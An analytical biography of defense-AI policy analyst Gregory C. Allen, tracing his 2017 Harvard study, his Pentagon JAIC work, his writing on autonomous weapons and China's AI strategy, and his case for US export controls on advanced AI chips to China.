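# Gregory C. Allen: from a Harvard study of AI and national security to US defense AI and chip export policy

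## Who Gregory Allen is and the posts Allen has held since 2017

Gregory C. Allen is a Washington policy analyst who writes about artificial intelligence, semiconductors and national security. In July 2017 Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs published "Artificial Intelligence and National Security" ("the 2017 study"), which he wrote with Taniel Chan. He then worked at a think tank, the Pentagon's AI office and a second think tank, and he now runs his own research firm. Since October 2022 much of his work has been about whether the United States should keep its most advanced AI chips out of China. He thinks it should and has made that case to Congress, where he opens his testimony by describing his time in government.

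An AI chip is a processor that does many similar calculations at once. The best-known kind, the graphics processing unit (GPU), was originally made for video games. Around 2010, researchers found effective ways to run machine learning on GPUs, which made training 10 to 20 times faster for many types of machine learning, according to *Understanding AI Technology* (Allen, 2020), a guide for Pentagon staff. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his Senate testimony from December 2025, Allen put the price of the leading chips at $25,000 to $60,000 each and the size of the largest cluster in March 2025 at more than 200,000 chips.

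An export control is a rule that forbids companies from selling or sending a technology abroad without a government license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls on chips. On October 7, 2022, BIS restricted the sale of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them to China.

### The 2017 study and CNAS

The 2017 study was a graduate project. Allen was taking a joint degree at Harvard's schools of government and business and had no staff post at the Belfer Center. The project had an outside client, Jason Matheny, then director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Allen described how the project began in a January 2020 episode of the podcast Practical AI, *How the U.S. military thinks about AI*. The Obama White House had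 published reports on AI in October 2016 and had discussed another on national security, but left that one for somebody else. Matheny asked Allen, as an outsider, to make a first attempt at the missing report.

His earlier jobs were mostly in corporate strategy. The Government Executive biography from his Pentagon years lists the space company Blue Origin and the consulting firm Avascent, and CNAS's *Gregory C. Allen* adds Samsung, the robot maker iRobot and the White House science office.

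Allen said on the podcast that he joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works on defense, after the study came out and officials took an interest in it. But the study itself lists him as an adjunct fellow at CNAS, and the host page of a CNAS podcast, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), introduced him as a new adjunct fellow on July 20, 2017. So he was appointed before the study was published, or at least alongside it. He later became an adjunct senior fellow and wrote or co-wrote seven reports, including a 2019 report on China's AI strategy. He also advised the Defense Department without pay, which led to his next job when the people setting up the Pentagon's new AI office asked him to help.

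### The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

In June 2018 the deputy secretary of defense, Patrick Shanahan, ordered the creation of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). The JAIC was supposed to take AI that companies and universities had already built and put it into military use. The military already had laboratories to invent new technology, including DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Allen said on Practical AI that, as a rule of thumb, problems solvable within five years suited the JAIC, while those that needed five to twenty years of research suited DARPA or the armed services' laboratories.

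The center's director was Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, a different man from the deputy secretary. Shanahan (2019) described its first projects in *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee that March. One would predict when H-60 helicopters needed maintenance. Others would speed up disaster relief, find intruders on military networks, and process surveillance imagery. The imagery work continued Project Maven, which he had run before. The JAIC was also to coordinate every Pentagon AI project above $15 million a year, but it would not control the money for those projects or how the services carried them out. The new office therefore depended heavily on persuasion, which helps explain why it wanted a chief of strategy and communications.

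Allen became the JAIC's chief of strategy and communications in 2019, but his biographies disagree about when he joined the center. Stevens (2019), in *Gregory C. Allen to Serve as Chief of Strategy and Communications*, announced the appointment for CNAS on September 10. *Gregory Allen*, a profile on the business directory The Org, lists him at the JAIC from February and includes "Senior Advisor" among his titles there. The directory is a weak source, since it also lists him as running a CSIS center from April 2022, a year before that center existed. But Allen said in his 2025 testimony that he had spent three years at the JAIC, which fits February better. He left in April 2022, a little over three years after February 2019 and about two years and seven months after that September. He most likely joined as an adviser in February and became chief of strategy and communications by September.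 He later became director of strategy and policy.

What he did there is harder to establish. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the think tank that hired him next, claimed in its hiring announcement (CSIS, 2022) that he "oversaw the development and implementation" of the Pentagon's AI strategy, drove reforms of policy and personnel, developed mechanisms for AI ethics and governance, and led frequent diplomatic engagements with foreign governments and militaries, including China's. A year later, USCC's *Gregory C. Allen*, a biography for a congressional commission on China, repeated the list almost word for word. The two therefore count as one source, which Allen presumably supplied.

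Allen said on the podcast that officials finished the Defense Department's AI strategy in the summer of 2018, and they published an unclassified summary in February 2019. Given those dates, he is very unlikely to have overseen its original development from inside the JAIC, though he may have advised on it from CNAS. According to the Government Executive biography, written while he was chief of strategy and communications, he "advises on" the strategy's development and implementation, and his own responsibilities are relations with industry and universities, market research, legislative affairs and public affairs. As director of strategy and policy, he may well have overseen how the department carried out or revised the strategy, which is a smaller role than the later biographies suggest.

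For workforce education, Allen wrote *Understanding AI Technology* (April 2020), a guide for managers and officers with no technical background. It explains how machine learning, in which the system derives its rules from examples, differs from software whose rules people write by hand. It also warns that machine learning has its own kinds of failure, both accidental and caused by attacks. Shanahan wrote the foreword and said he wished he had had such a guide when he began Project Maven. The guide carries a disclaimer that the views are Allen's alone.

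In his official 2020 guide, Allen wrote that nearly all machine learning systems ran on commodity hardware and nearly all the best algorithms were free to anyone, so having enough of the right data tended to be the key. In December 2025, however, he told senators that denying China advanced chips was the most strategically significant American move in the AI race so far. The difference is partly due to the guide's audience, since a program manager in 2020 who wanted to predict helicopter repairs was short of data but could rent computing power. It also reflects how much more computing the leading systems had come to need.

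Allen appears to have had a supporting role in the Pentagon's work on AI ethics, at least at the start. The Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers, to propose principles for military AI. After 15 months of work and three public forums, the board recommended on October 31, 2019 that military AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Allen said on Practical AI that he took no part in writing these principles. He had advised the board on how to word recommendations so that the Pentagon's bureaucracy could act on them. He explained that the law of war already settles when force is legitimate, and that the principles address how a commander who means to obey that law can know the machine will do as intended. He compared this to aviation, where selling tickets on an airliner is ethical today but would have been unethical in 1903, because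 nobody could yet make the aircraft safe enough. The department later had to turn the principles into procedures, and the biographies' phrase about "mechanisms" for ethics probably refers to that work. Public documents do not show which of those mechanisms were Allen's.

### The talks with China's military

The claim about diplomacy with China matters most for what follows, because Allen's later arguments depend partly on how he judges Beijing's intentions. His 2022 CSIS commentary, *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, says that while he was director of strategy and policy, the Defense Department twice asked the Chinese military for a dialogue on reducing the risks of military AI, and that the Chinese side refused both times to put the subject on the agenda. The exchange was unclassified, but the US government had not publicly acknowledged it, so the evidence for that period is Allen's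 own account.

Allen was worried about an accident, such as a Chinese early-warning system that uses AI wrongly reporting an American surprise attack and China "retaliating". Making American systems safer would not prevent that. Several Chinese figures had called for talks on such risks, including Zhou Bo, a senior colonel, in the *New York Times* in 2020. Allen complained that China got credit for these appeals while its armed forces declined to meet. He argued that the Chinese foreign ministry's statements at the United Nations were no substitute, because the ministry is part of the government and the military answers to the Communist Party instead.

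Allen's biographies mention "frequent diplomatic engagements" that included China, and in his 2025 testimony he said he had "participated directly" in government-to-government conversations with China and its military related to AI. Neither statement is false, since a meeting in which one side asks for a dialogue and the other declines is still a conversation related to AI. But the biographies suggest more productive meetings than Allen described in his 2022 commentary, which is the better guide because it is more specific and less flattering. The commentary also shows that he left government with a firsthand reason to doubt that China would negotiate about military AI, though that is not evidence that export controls work.

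In December 2021 Kathleen Hicks, by then deputy secretary of defense, created a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Her memo of February 1, 2022, in the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), made the office the JAIC's successor and gave it the JAIC's authority to buy technology. The new office also absorbed the Defense Digital Service, the Advana data platform and the chief data officer. It reached full operation on June 1, according to Demarest's *Pentagon's AI data office fully operational as leadership posts filled* (2022). Allen left during the merger, and CSIS announced his arrival on April 14, 2022.

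### CSIS and the argument over autonomous weapons

CSIS hired Allen to direct a new project on AI governance and made him a senior fellow in its technology program. Some of his first writing there was about the Pentagon, which he had just left. Allen thought that many of the people bound by Directive 3000.09, which has set the Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, had misread it. In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (CSIS, 2022), he pointed out that the directive neither bans such weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", a phrase that never appears in Pentagon policy.

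The directive covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Machine learning is not part of the definition. Allen's example was the Israeli Harpy, a decades-old drone that circles an area for up to nine hours, compares radar signals with a stored library and attacks the source of a match. If an American office wants to build an autonomous weapon, the weapon must either qualify for an exemption, as cyber weapons do, or pass a senior review in which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries certify that it meets eleven additional requirements. According to Allen, no office had tried to get a weapon through this review.

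Allen named two officers who he said had the policy wrong. One, an army colonel who worked on defenses against drones, had said that policy required a human somewhere in the decision to fire. "He is simply wrong," Allen wrote. The mistake mattered because the directive expressly exempts from review some of the uses of autonomy that the colonel thought it forbade. Allen's case against the other officer, General Mike Murray, is weaker. Murray had said that he personally insisted on a human taking part in any decision to kill, and that he thought this was well within current policy. He could hold to a stricter standard than the policy requires without misunderstanding it.

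Allen wanted the Pentagon to define "AI-enabled", to clarify which features make a weapon autonomous and which weapons need the review, and to decide what happens when developers retrain a machine learning model on new data. Models need frequent retraining as conditions in the field change, and if every update required another full review, the requirement would be impossible to meet. He proposed that the reviewers approve the procedure for producing data and testing updates, and specify in advance which new features would require a second review.

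The Pentagon issued its revised directive in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of it, told reporters that a weapon would need a new review if it changed enough, and that the new text made it clearer that the listed exemptions were exemptions, according to Defense One's *When May a Robot Kill?* (2023). Both points overlap with Allen's requests, but the department had announced the update before he published them, so the overlap is poor evidence that he influenced it. Allen told Defense One that the department wanted a high bar for such weapons, "but not a ban".

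### Who paid, and what came after

On April 3, 2023, CSIS opened the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies, later called the Wadhwani AI Center, with Allen as founding director. CSIS (2023) disclosed at the launch that Romesh Wadhwani, a CSIS trustee and Silicon Valley entrepreneur who has founded and led software and AI companies, had committed $5 million to the center. Allen's October 2022 report on the chip controls came out about six months before CSIS announced that commitment. CSIS takes no specific policy positions and attributes each publication's views to its author, so the case for the controls is Allen's own.

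By the end of 2025 Allen had given up the directorship. The Senate's copy of his testimony, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), is dated December 2 and gives his title as "Senior Advisor". CSIS now lists him as a former adviser. By mid-2026 he was founder and chief executive of Decision Tree Research, an independent firm that studies the geopolitics of strategic technologies. It has a newsletter called Decision Tree. He also hosts The AI Power Podcast, a weekly program on AI policy.

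Allen's current biography claims more influence for him than the older ones did. The version for SEMICON Taiwan, a chip industry trade show in September 2026, is titled *Mr. Gregory Allen* and credits him with more than a decade of leading work that shaped American and allied policy. It applies a quotation from *The Economist*, "very much at the center of the formulation of current U.S. policy", to two of his CSIS reports: "Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI", from October 2022, and a 2024 study of the effects of the American and allied controls. The biography doesn't give the article's title or date, so a reader cannot tell whether the magazine was giving its own judgment or quoting somebody, or whether the words referred to the reports, to Allen or to CSIS. The 2022 report analyzed rules that BIS had already published on October 7, so it cannot have shaped the original controls,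 though it may have affected how officials defended and revised them.

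## What Allen argued before the chip controls: the 2017 study and the 2019 report on China

Allen wrote two long works relevant to the chip controls before BIS issued them in October 2022, but he did not recommend such controls in either. In the 2017 study, he and Taniel Chan examined how the US government had managed earlier military technologies and what that implied for AI. His February 2019 CNAS report, on how China's leaders saw AI, has much more to do with chips.

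### The four cases

Allen and Chan expected future progress in AI to change national security at least as much as nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology had, so they used those four technologies as case studies. They compared the technologies by destructive potential, cost, complexity, overlap between military and civilian uses, and the difficulty of monitoring other countries' activities. They also scored the government's handling of each technology against three goals: preserving American leadership, supporting peaceful use and managing catastrophic risk.

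The dimensions affect how much control a government can hope for. A nuclear weapon is enormously destructive, but building one takes uranium or plutonium, large plants and a lot of money, and other countries can watch for the plants. Allen and Chan thought AI might be very powerful and cheap, and that a country could develop it with few physical signs for outsiders to detect. They called this a potential "worst-case scenario".

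One of their examples was the long-range delivery drone. Once companies sell such drones, a weak state or a terrorist group can buy a crude version of the precision strike that used to require an advanced military. Another example was long, sophisticated hacking campaigns, which take a lot of skilled labor. AI might automate most of that labor and make it available on the black market. Allen made a similar point in an online question session, which Nextgov's *Now Is the Time to Think About How Artificial Intelligence Will Change War* covered in August 2017. He contrasted stealth technology, so expensive and complicated that "nobody else can do it", with AI, which "might be cheap and easy and widely available".

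The study covers only four cases, and the scores are the authors' own judgments, so it can't show which of the five dimensions made a technology easier or harder to manage. It is more useful as a collection of precedents.

### What Allen and Chan took from the precedents

Allen and Chan judged that nobody could prevent wider military use of AI, and they wanted governments to aim instead to manage it safely and effectively. In 1899 the major powers had signed a treaty at The Hague that banned the military use of aircraft, but by the First World War they were bombing each other from the air. "Some technologies are so powerful as to be irresistible," Allen told Simonite (2017), in *AI Could Revolutionize War as much as Nukes*, and he thought militaries had reached the same conclusion about AI.

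The Hague ban is weaker evidence than it sounds. As Simonite explained, it was a moratorium that expired after five years, so the powers declined to renew a promise rather than breaking a permanent one. They had also made the promise before anyone had flown a powered airplane, when they had little to give up. The study's own biotech case supports the opposite conclusion, because the United States gave up an aggressive biological weapons program as such weapons became cheaper and simpler. Allen and Chan's claim was about military AI in general and allowed for exceptions, since they recommended that the government study which uses of AI it should restrict by treaty.

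They also argued from the history of biological weapons that the United States gains when key military technologies are "complex and expensive", because it can afford them and most of its enemies can't. Their example of an investment that gave a lasting edge was stealth aircraft. They wanted the government to look for ways to make military AI similarly complex and expensive. The commercial market has since done some of this without the Pentagon's help. At the lowest price Allen gave senators in 2025, the chips in the largest cluster he described would cost at least $5 billion. Running a finished model is still far cheaper than training one, so the 2017 worry about cheap AI applies better to the spread of existing systems than to building new ones.

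In the 2017 study, the example that comes closest to an argument for export controls is Britain's sale of Rolls-Royce Nene jet engines to the Soviet Union after the Second World War. Soviet engineers copied the engines for the MiG-15 fighter, which then flew against American pilots in Korea. Allen and Chan used the case to show that failing to recognize a dual-use technology, meaning one with both civilian and military uses, can lead to deaths. But they concluded from it that government must both promote and restrain commercial activity, and they counted the size of the American digital technology industry as an enormous advantage.

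The Nene case fits exports of chipmaking equipment better than exports of chips. A skilled engineering team in the 1940s could take a jet engine apart and build another. A company that buys an advanced chip today can't copy it without the factory equipment, so the worry about selling chips is mostly about what the buyer will do with them.

### The recommendations, and what happened to the ninth

The study ends with 11 recommendations, which Allen and Chan grouped under their three goals:

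- **Preserve US technological leadership (1–4).** The Defense Department should run war games about AI, pay for long-term strategic analysis, and favor research that offers lasting advantages or reduces key risks. Defense and intelligence agencies should invest heavily in "counter-AI", for attack as well as defense.
- **Support peaceful use (5–7).** Congress should give more money for basic AI research to agencies such as DARPA and the National Science Foundation. The Pentagon should ask companies what dual-use AI they can offer, and In-Q-Tel, which invests in startups on behalf of the intelligence agencies, should get more resources.
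- **Manage catastrophic risks (8–11).** Besides the study of possible treaties, the government should set up dedicated AI-safety organizations in defense and intelligence, fund research on fail-safe systems, and look for technical ways to counter AI-made forgeries.

Most of this is about research money and organization, and none of it would limit what American companies can sell abroad.

Recommendation 9, on safety organizations, rested on the study's most consistent finding, that in all four cases safety improved when the government created a formal organization for it and gave it resources, including enough authority to "win bureaucratic fights". The government seems never to have set up quite the kind of organization Allen and Chan had in mind. The JAIC and the office that replaced it employed people to work on responsible AI, but the main job of both organizations was to get AI into use,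 which left those people poorly placed to win such fights. The National Security Agency announced an AI Security Center in September 2023, but mainly to protect AI systems from theft and attack. The best-known federal body with "AI safety" in its name, the AI Safety Institute, belonged to the Commerce Department, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

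### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Comparing AI with nuclear weapons has since become common. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that make the comparison, including the 2017 study. One of the sharper critiques, the AI Frontiers commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), makes three objections. First, AI is a general-purpose technology, and most of its uses have nothing to do with weapons. Second, it has no input that governments can withhold as easily as enriched uranium, although chips come closest. Third, AI becomes more useful gradually as it improves, whereas even an old, crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position.

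The first two objections only slightly weaken the 2017 study. Allen and Chan used three other cases besides nuclear weapons, and they thought AI might be harder to manage because it is cheap and hard to observe. Allen soon accepted the critics' main point. CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which he co-wrote, compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine and rejects the comparison with a single weapon such as a nuclear device.

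The objection about continuous value is more serious. If second-best AI still brings most of the benefits, a country that stays a year or two behind loses much less than a country that fails to get nuclear weapons. It also becomes hard to tell when a policy of denial has worked.

Hatz defends the comparison by arguing that we can learn from it even where the technologies differ, for example that a policy which worked for nuclear weapons won't work for AI. That seems right for the study's advice on safety organizations, which doesn't depend on AI resembling a bomb. It gives less support to the claim that AI will be as transformative as nuclear weapons, a forecast that the historical cases couldn't establish.

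### Four trips to China

Allen went to China four times for conferences in the second half of 2018. He met foreign ministry officials, heads of military AI research organizations, think-tank experts and company executives. He set out 16 judgments in his 2019 CNAS report, *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, and warned that any attempt to generalize about so large a leadership was "essentially guaranteed to oversimplify".

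Allen found that China's leaders, including Xi Jinping, considered AI critical to future military and economic power. They wanted to lead the world in AI and to depend less on foreign technology. They also saw a chance to "leapfrog" the United States. A Chinese think-tank scholar told him that Washington would probably spend too much maintaining its existing weapons and too little on the new systems that would make them obsolete.

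The same people worried about an arms race. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, publicly called for cooperation against the threat from AI. A senior scholar at a military think tank privately told Allen that he favored something like arms control but thought it would be unusually difficult because AI is cheap, spreads easily and is hard to monitor. His description almost exactly matches the worst case in the 2017 study, but it may not be independent support, because a Chinese government think tank had published a summary of that study in September 2018.

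Allen pointed out that despite these worries, Chinese companies were already exporting armed drones with a good deal of autonomy. An executive at Norinco, one of China's largest arms makers, predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. Allen didn't think this proved the officials insincere, since governments often lament arms races while taking part in them. He was more suspicious of China's proposal at the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which defined them so narrowly that the ban would have been useless.

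Specialists on China took the report seriously. *Syllabus*, a reading list on AI in China by Ding, Fischer and colleagues (2020), includes it under both general overviews and international security. The list also includes works that questioned the idea of a US–China race, among them an article by Michael Horowitz, who thought that the obsession with the two countries might hide how much AI would help smaller powers. The 2017 study had made a similar prediction about small countries, but Allen concentrated on China in the 2019 report.

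Allen complained that Chinese institutions routinely translated American reports while Washington neglected Chinese ones. Jeffrey Ding, who translated Chinese writing on AI for the newsletter ChinAI, described the same imbalance in *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI* (2019), noting that Chinese outlets translated major Western news about AI within a day or two. But Ding also thought that Westerners had a hyped-up view of China's abilities, according to The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019).

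This second complaint was about Westerners in general, and it applies only partly to the CNAS report. Allen accepted the judgment of researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing that China was in the top rank and in a race of "two giants" with the United States. Their evidence included counts of papers and patents. But Allen also reported that more than half of the Chinese papers had foreign co-authors, and that Tsinghua had found 977 top AI researchers in China compared with 5,518 in the United States.

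### ZTE and the shift to chips

Of China's weaknesses, the one in semiconductors mattered most for Allen's later work. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecom equipment that had violated a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE couldn't replace its American components and quickly went from profit to near bankruptcy. The Trump administration lifted the ban that July, after ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion.

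In a speech to China's legislators that November, which Allen quoted at length, Tan Tieniu, a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said the country had to avoid "repeating this disaster" and build technology it could control. Jack Ma, co-founder of the internet company Alibaba, pointed out that Americans controlled the chip market and might suddenly stop selling.

Allen predicted that, apart from military applications, national competition in AI would shift to the semiconductor industry. He credited the researcher Tim Hwang with publishing the idea first, and experts at Tsinghua had written in a 2018 white paper, "No chip, no AI". Companies had been able to get ahead by collecting more data, but most data is useful for only one application. Health records, for example, don't help anyone build a driverless car. Developers were also learning to generate data by simulation. AlphaGo,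 the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned partly from human games, while its much stronger successor learned only by playing against itself. The driverless car company Waymo drove 2.5 billion miles in simulators in one year and 3 million on real roads. Simulation and training on large data sets both take a lot of computing, so the supply of chips increasingly limited the best systems.

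Allen wrote this a year before his Pentagon guide, so he hadn't overlooked chips when he put data first there.

### Why Allen thought China would do well in AI chips

Despite China's dependence, Allen called its prospects in AI chips strong, and probably stronger than in semiconductors overall. He reasoned that if custom designs could make up for older factories, AI chips were a good market for China to enter. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing by a size in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. The best factories were then at 7nm, while China's most advanced manufacturers were only introducing 14nm. But Google had made its first custom AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit, on a 28nm process that was already widely available in China, and it claimed that the chip handled AI work 15 to 30 times faster than GPUs of the time. China also had good chip designers,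 above all at Huawei.

The Google result was weaker support than it looked. Google had compared its chip with Nvidia's K80, a GPU also made at 28nm. The test showed that a specialized design can beat a general one from the same generation of factory, but not whether it could match a specialized design from a newer factory. Nvidia began adding specialized AI circuits to its GPUs in 2017. Google's first chip also couldn't train models, the task that needed the most computing. It could only run models that were already trained.

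Allen expected China to win a defensible advantage in many AI applications within five years, and at least to narrow the gap in many kinds of semiconductor. He thought a Chinese economic crisis or a major change in US policy to make America more competitive might prevent this. The US introduced its chip controls in October 2022, before the five years ended in early 2024. The controls were a major policy change, though of a different kind from the one he had named, and they make his forecast hard to judge.

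The CNAS report already contains many of the facts behind the later case for controls. No Chinese company could make the equipment needed to manufacture 7nm chips, and the leading suppliers were in the United States, Japan, South Korea and Europe. That made the equipment a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain that few firms or countries control. Allen listed access to it as one of China's two main obstacles, along with a shortage of skilled workers. He also described how commercial technology reached China's armed forces, partly through the policy now usually called military-civil fusion. In an April 2019 talk, he named this policy and the surveillance apparatus as the two vehicles for China's military use of AI, according to NSI's summary, *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019). He mentioned that European suppliers had recently agreed to sell 7nm equipment to Chinese companies, but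 he didn't suggest that anyone stop them.

His advice to Washington was mostly about America. He wanted policymakers to build up expertise on Chinese AI, and he thought that leading the world would take funding, focus and large changes at home. American leaders, he wrote, had stronger tools for improving their own country's competitiveness than for influencing China's, and "should prioritize accordingly". By his account, the ZTE case and a 2015 ban on selling chips to Chinese supercomputing centers had both strengthened Chinese leaders' belief in self-reliance. He also expected China to make better use of foreign technology than the Soviet Union had, because China put what it acquired into companies that could compete in world markets, while the Soviets had given most of their smuggled chipmaking equipment to the military. He did not propose in the report that Washington treat China's AI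 industry as it had treated ZTE.

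## Allen's case for denying China advanced AI chips

In October 2022 BIS tried to do to China's AI industry roughly what the Commerce Department had done to ZTE, and Allen approved. He explained the new rules four days after they came out, in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. Most of the report is his interpretation of what the Biden administration wanted. Its harshest line, that Washington was "strangling with an intent to kill" large parts of the Chinese technology industry, is part of that interpretation. He gives his own, milder verdict later, calling the policy "an astutely targeted step forward" for American security and technology. He was blunter in a 2023 commentary, CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, writing that "blocking sales to China as a whole was overdue".

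### Why a ban on the whole country

Allen's argument starts from the premise that AI is valuable to militaries. In 2022 he supported this mainly by pointing out that American and Chinese leaders, including Xi Jinping, believed it. The 2023 commentary has better evidence. Project Maven showed that the Pentagon's ordinary computers couldn't handle modern AI, so the Pentagon had to buy large numbers of GPUs. Maven's budget eventually passed $250 million a year, and a significant share went to this kind of computing. China's military started its own AI program at about the same time and needed the same chips. Armed forces clearly want AI chips, though this doesn't show how much the chips would help them in a war.

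The next step in Allen's argument is military-civil fusion, which gives the Chinese military two ways to benefit from chips that a Chinese company buys legally. The company can resell the chips to the military, or it can use them to build AI and make that AI available to the military. A ban on sales to military buyers would not stop the second even if everyone obeyed it.

Allen then argued that narrower bans had already failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centers, including the National University of Defense Technology. The university kept building some of the world's leading supercomputers with the banned processors, which shell companies bought for it. In the 2023 commentary, he also cited a Georgetown University review of 21,088 Chinese military purchasing contracts from 2020, in which every AI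 chip purchase specified an American product. He concluded that the only realistic way to keep the chips from the military was to stop selling them to anyone in China.

The Intel case is good evidence that buyers can evade bans on named entities, but weaker evidence that a country-wide ban will be evaded less, since a shell company can also buy chips in a third country. A country-wide ban does make evasion harder, because smugglers must get chips across a border instead of just reselling legally imported ones inside China. Stan (2026), in *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*, reports that a US congressional commission said in November 2026 that the Chinese military was still trying to get Nvidia's best chips and that export controls were keeping it behind.

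### Four restrictions that depend on each other

The chip ban became public in early September 2022, about a month before the rest of the policy, and critics objected that it would help China in the long run. They argued that Chinese chip designers couldn't win customers from Nvidia, and without customers they couldn't get good enough to compete. If Nvidia had to leave, they would get its customers. Allen called this reasoning sound and thought a ban on chips alone "would not make sense". He defends the full policy by arguing that each of the other restrictions blocks a way around the ban.

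China's first alternative would be to design its own chips. Three companies with most of their staff in the United States dominate the market for the software that engineers use to lay out the billions of transistors on a chip, so the US restricted China's access to it. Chinese designers could still use pirated or older copies, so BIS also made it hard for them to find a factory to make their chips.

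It did this with two legal tools. The Entity List is a Commerce Department blacklist of foreign organizations. Suppliers need a license to sell them American technology, and BIS often presumes it will refuse. The foreign direct product rule extends American export rules to goods that foreign companies make abroad using American software or equipment. Every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, so the US can forbid a Taiwanese factory from making a Chinese company's AI chips. A factory that disobeys risks losing its suppliers.

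The Trump administration had already tried this on Huawei, which it put on the Entity List in May 2019. Huawei replaced American chips with its own designs and had them made in Taiwan. The administration then applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei's designs in May 2020 and to nearly all its chip purchases that August. Huawei's revenue fell 28.5 percent in 2021, according to Allen's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* (CSIS, October 2023).

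Chinese designers who could no longer use foreign factories would turn to factories in China. The third restriction therefore covers the equipment needed to make advanced chips, which for processors meant roughly 16nm and below. The fourth covers American components that Chinese companies would need to build that equipment themselves. Allen thought the American advantage would last longest in equipment, because China would have to reproduce seven decades of work.

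### The chip threshold and Nvidia's way under it

As Allen described the chip ban in 2022, a chip needed a license only if it could perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and had an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The interconnect carries data between chips, so it matters most when thousands of them train one model. The administration required both conditions because it hoped to restrict data center chips but not those in video game consoles.

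Allen's figure of 600 for the interconnect condition matches the rule's text, as set out by the law firm Covington (2022). His other figure, 300 trillion operations per second, is a simplification. The rule multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, and sets the limit at 4,800. AI training often uses 16-bit numbers, and 4,800 divided by 16 is 300.

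Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992, and its interconnect runs at 600 gigabytes per second. It met both conditions, so Nvidia could no longer sell it to China without a license. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but an interconnect of 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 met only one condition, so it was legal to sell there without a license. The H800 was a similarly modified version of the newer H100.

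Allen's March 2025 CSIS report, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, explained how Nvidia managed this so quickly. Nvidia builds electrical fuses into its chips so that it can switch off defective parts after manufacture. It blew fuses on finished A100s to slow the interconnect. The H800 required a minor redesign. American officials hadn't known this was possible. They had expected a new chip for China to take years, and Chinese customers to make do with the 2017 V100 in the meantime.

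Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022. The government didn't fix it until October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the interconnect condition, so that the A800's score was enough to require a license. In the year before the fix, Nvidia sold more than $9 billion of products to China, though not all of them were AI chips. Allen's 2022 report lists many gaps in the policy, but not this one. By 2025 he was calling the first set of controls flawed.

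### The gaps Allen did see

Allen warned in 2022 that the ban didn't cover Chinese-owned data centers outside China. He imagined a Chinese cloud company buying 10 percent more chips than it needed for dozens of foreign sites and smuggling the extras home. The gap turned out to be bigger, because a company can use chips in a foreign data center without moving them. By November 2026, large data centers in Malaysia had become an important, legal source of Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. That month the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licenses for data centers in Malaysia and four other countries.

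He also complained that the government blacklisted companies too slowly, given that a Chinese organization could set up a new shell company in days or weeks. Commerce had not put Cambricon, a leading Chinese AI chip designer, on the Entity List in time for the new rules, although Cambricon's customers included companies that supplied supercomputers to the Chinese military.

The controls were also unilateral. Allen wanted Japan and the Netherlands to join because they make much of the equipment that American companies don't, and they agreed to in early 2023. In his testimony to a congressional commission that April, *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (2023), Allen added a fifth element of the policy, which was to keep China from turning to American allies.

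Allen thought that perhaps the most important gap was BIS's lack of money to enforce the export controls. In the 2023 testimony, he said that its analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel, and that their databases crashed routinely. He and his CSIS colleagues proposed another $44.6 million a year, including $25 million for better technology and the staff to use it. They wanted BIS to be able to detect automatically, for example, that a supposed tractor manufacturer had the same phone number as a supplier to the Russian military.

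### Huawei's phone

On August 29, 2023, Huawei released the Mate60 Pro, a smartphone with a 7nm processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. The October 2022 controls were supposed to push SMIC back to technology less advanced than 14nm. Allen accepted in the CSIS report on Huawei that this had failed and that SMIC had advanced.

Part of the explanation is that BIS imposed the controls after SMIC had already passed the level BIS wanted to hold it below. In 2022 Allen wrote that SMIC had reached mass production at 14nm only that year, eight years after Intel. But in his 2023 report he wrote that SMIC had been making 14nm chips since 2019 and was selling 7nm chips by July 2022 at the latest.

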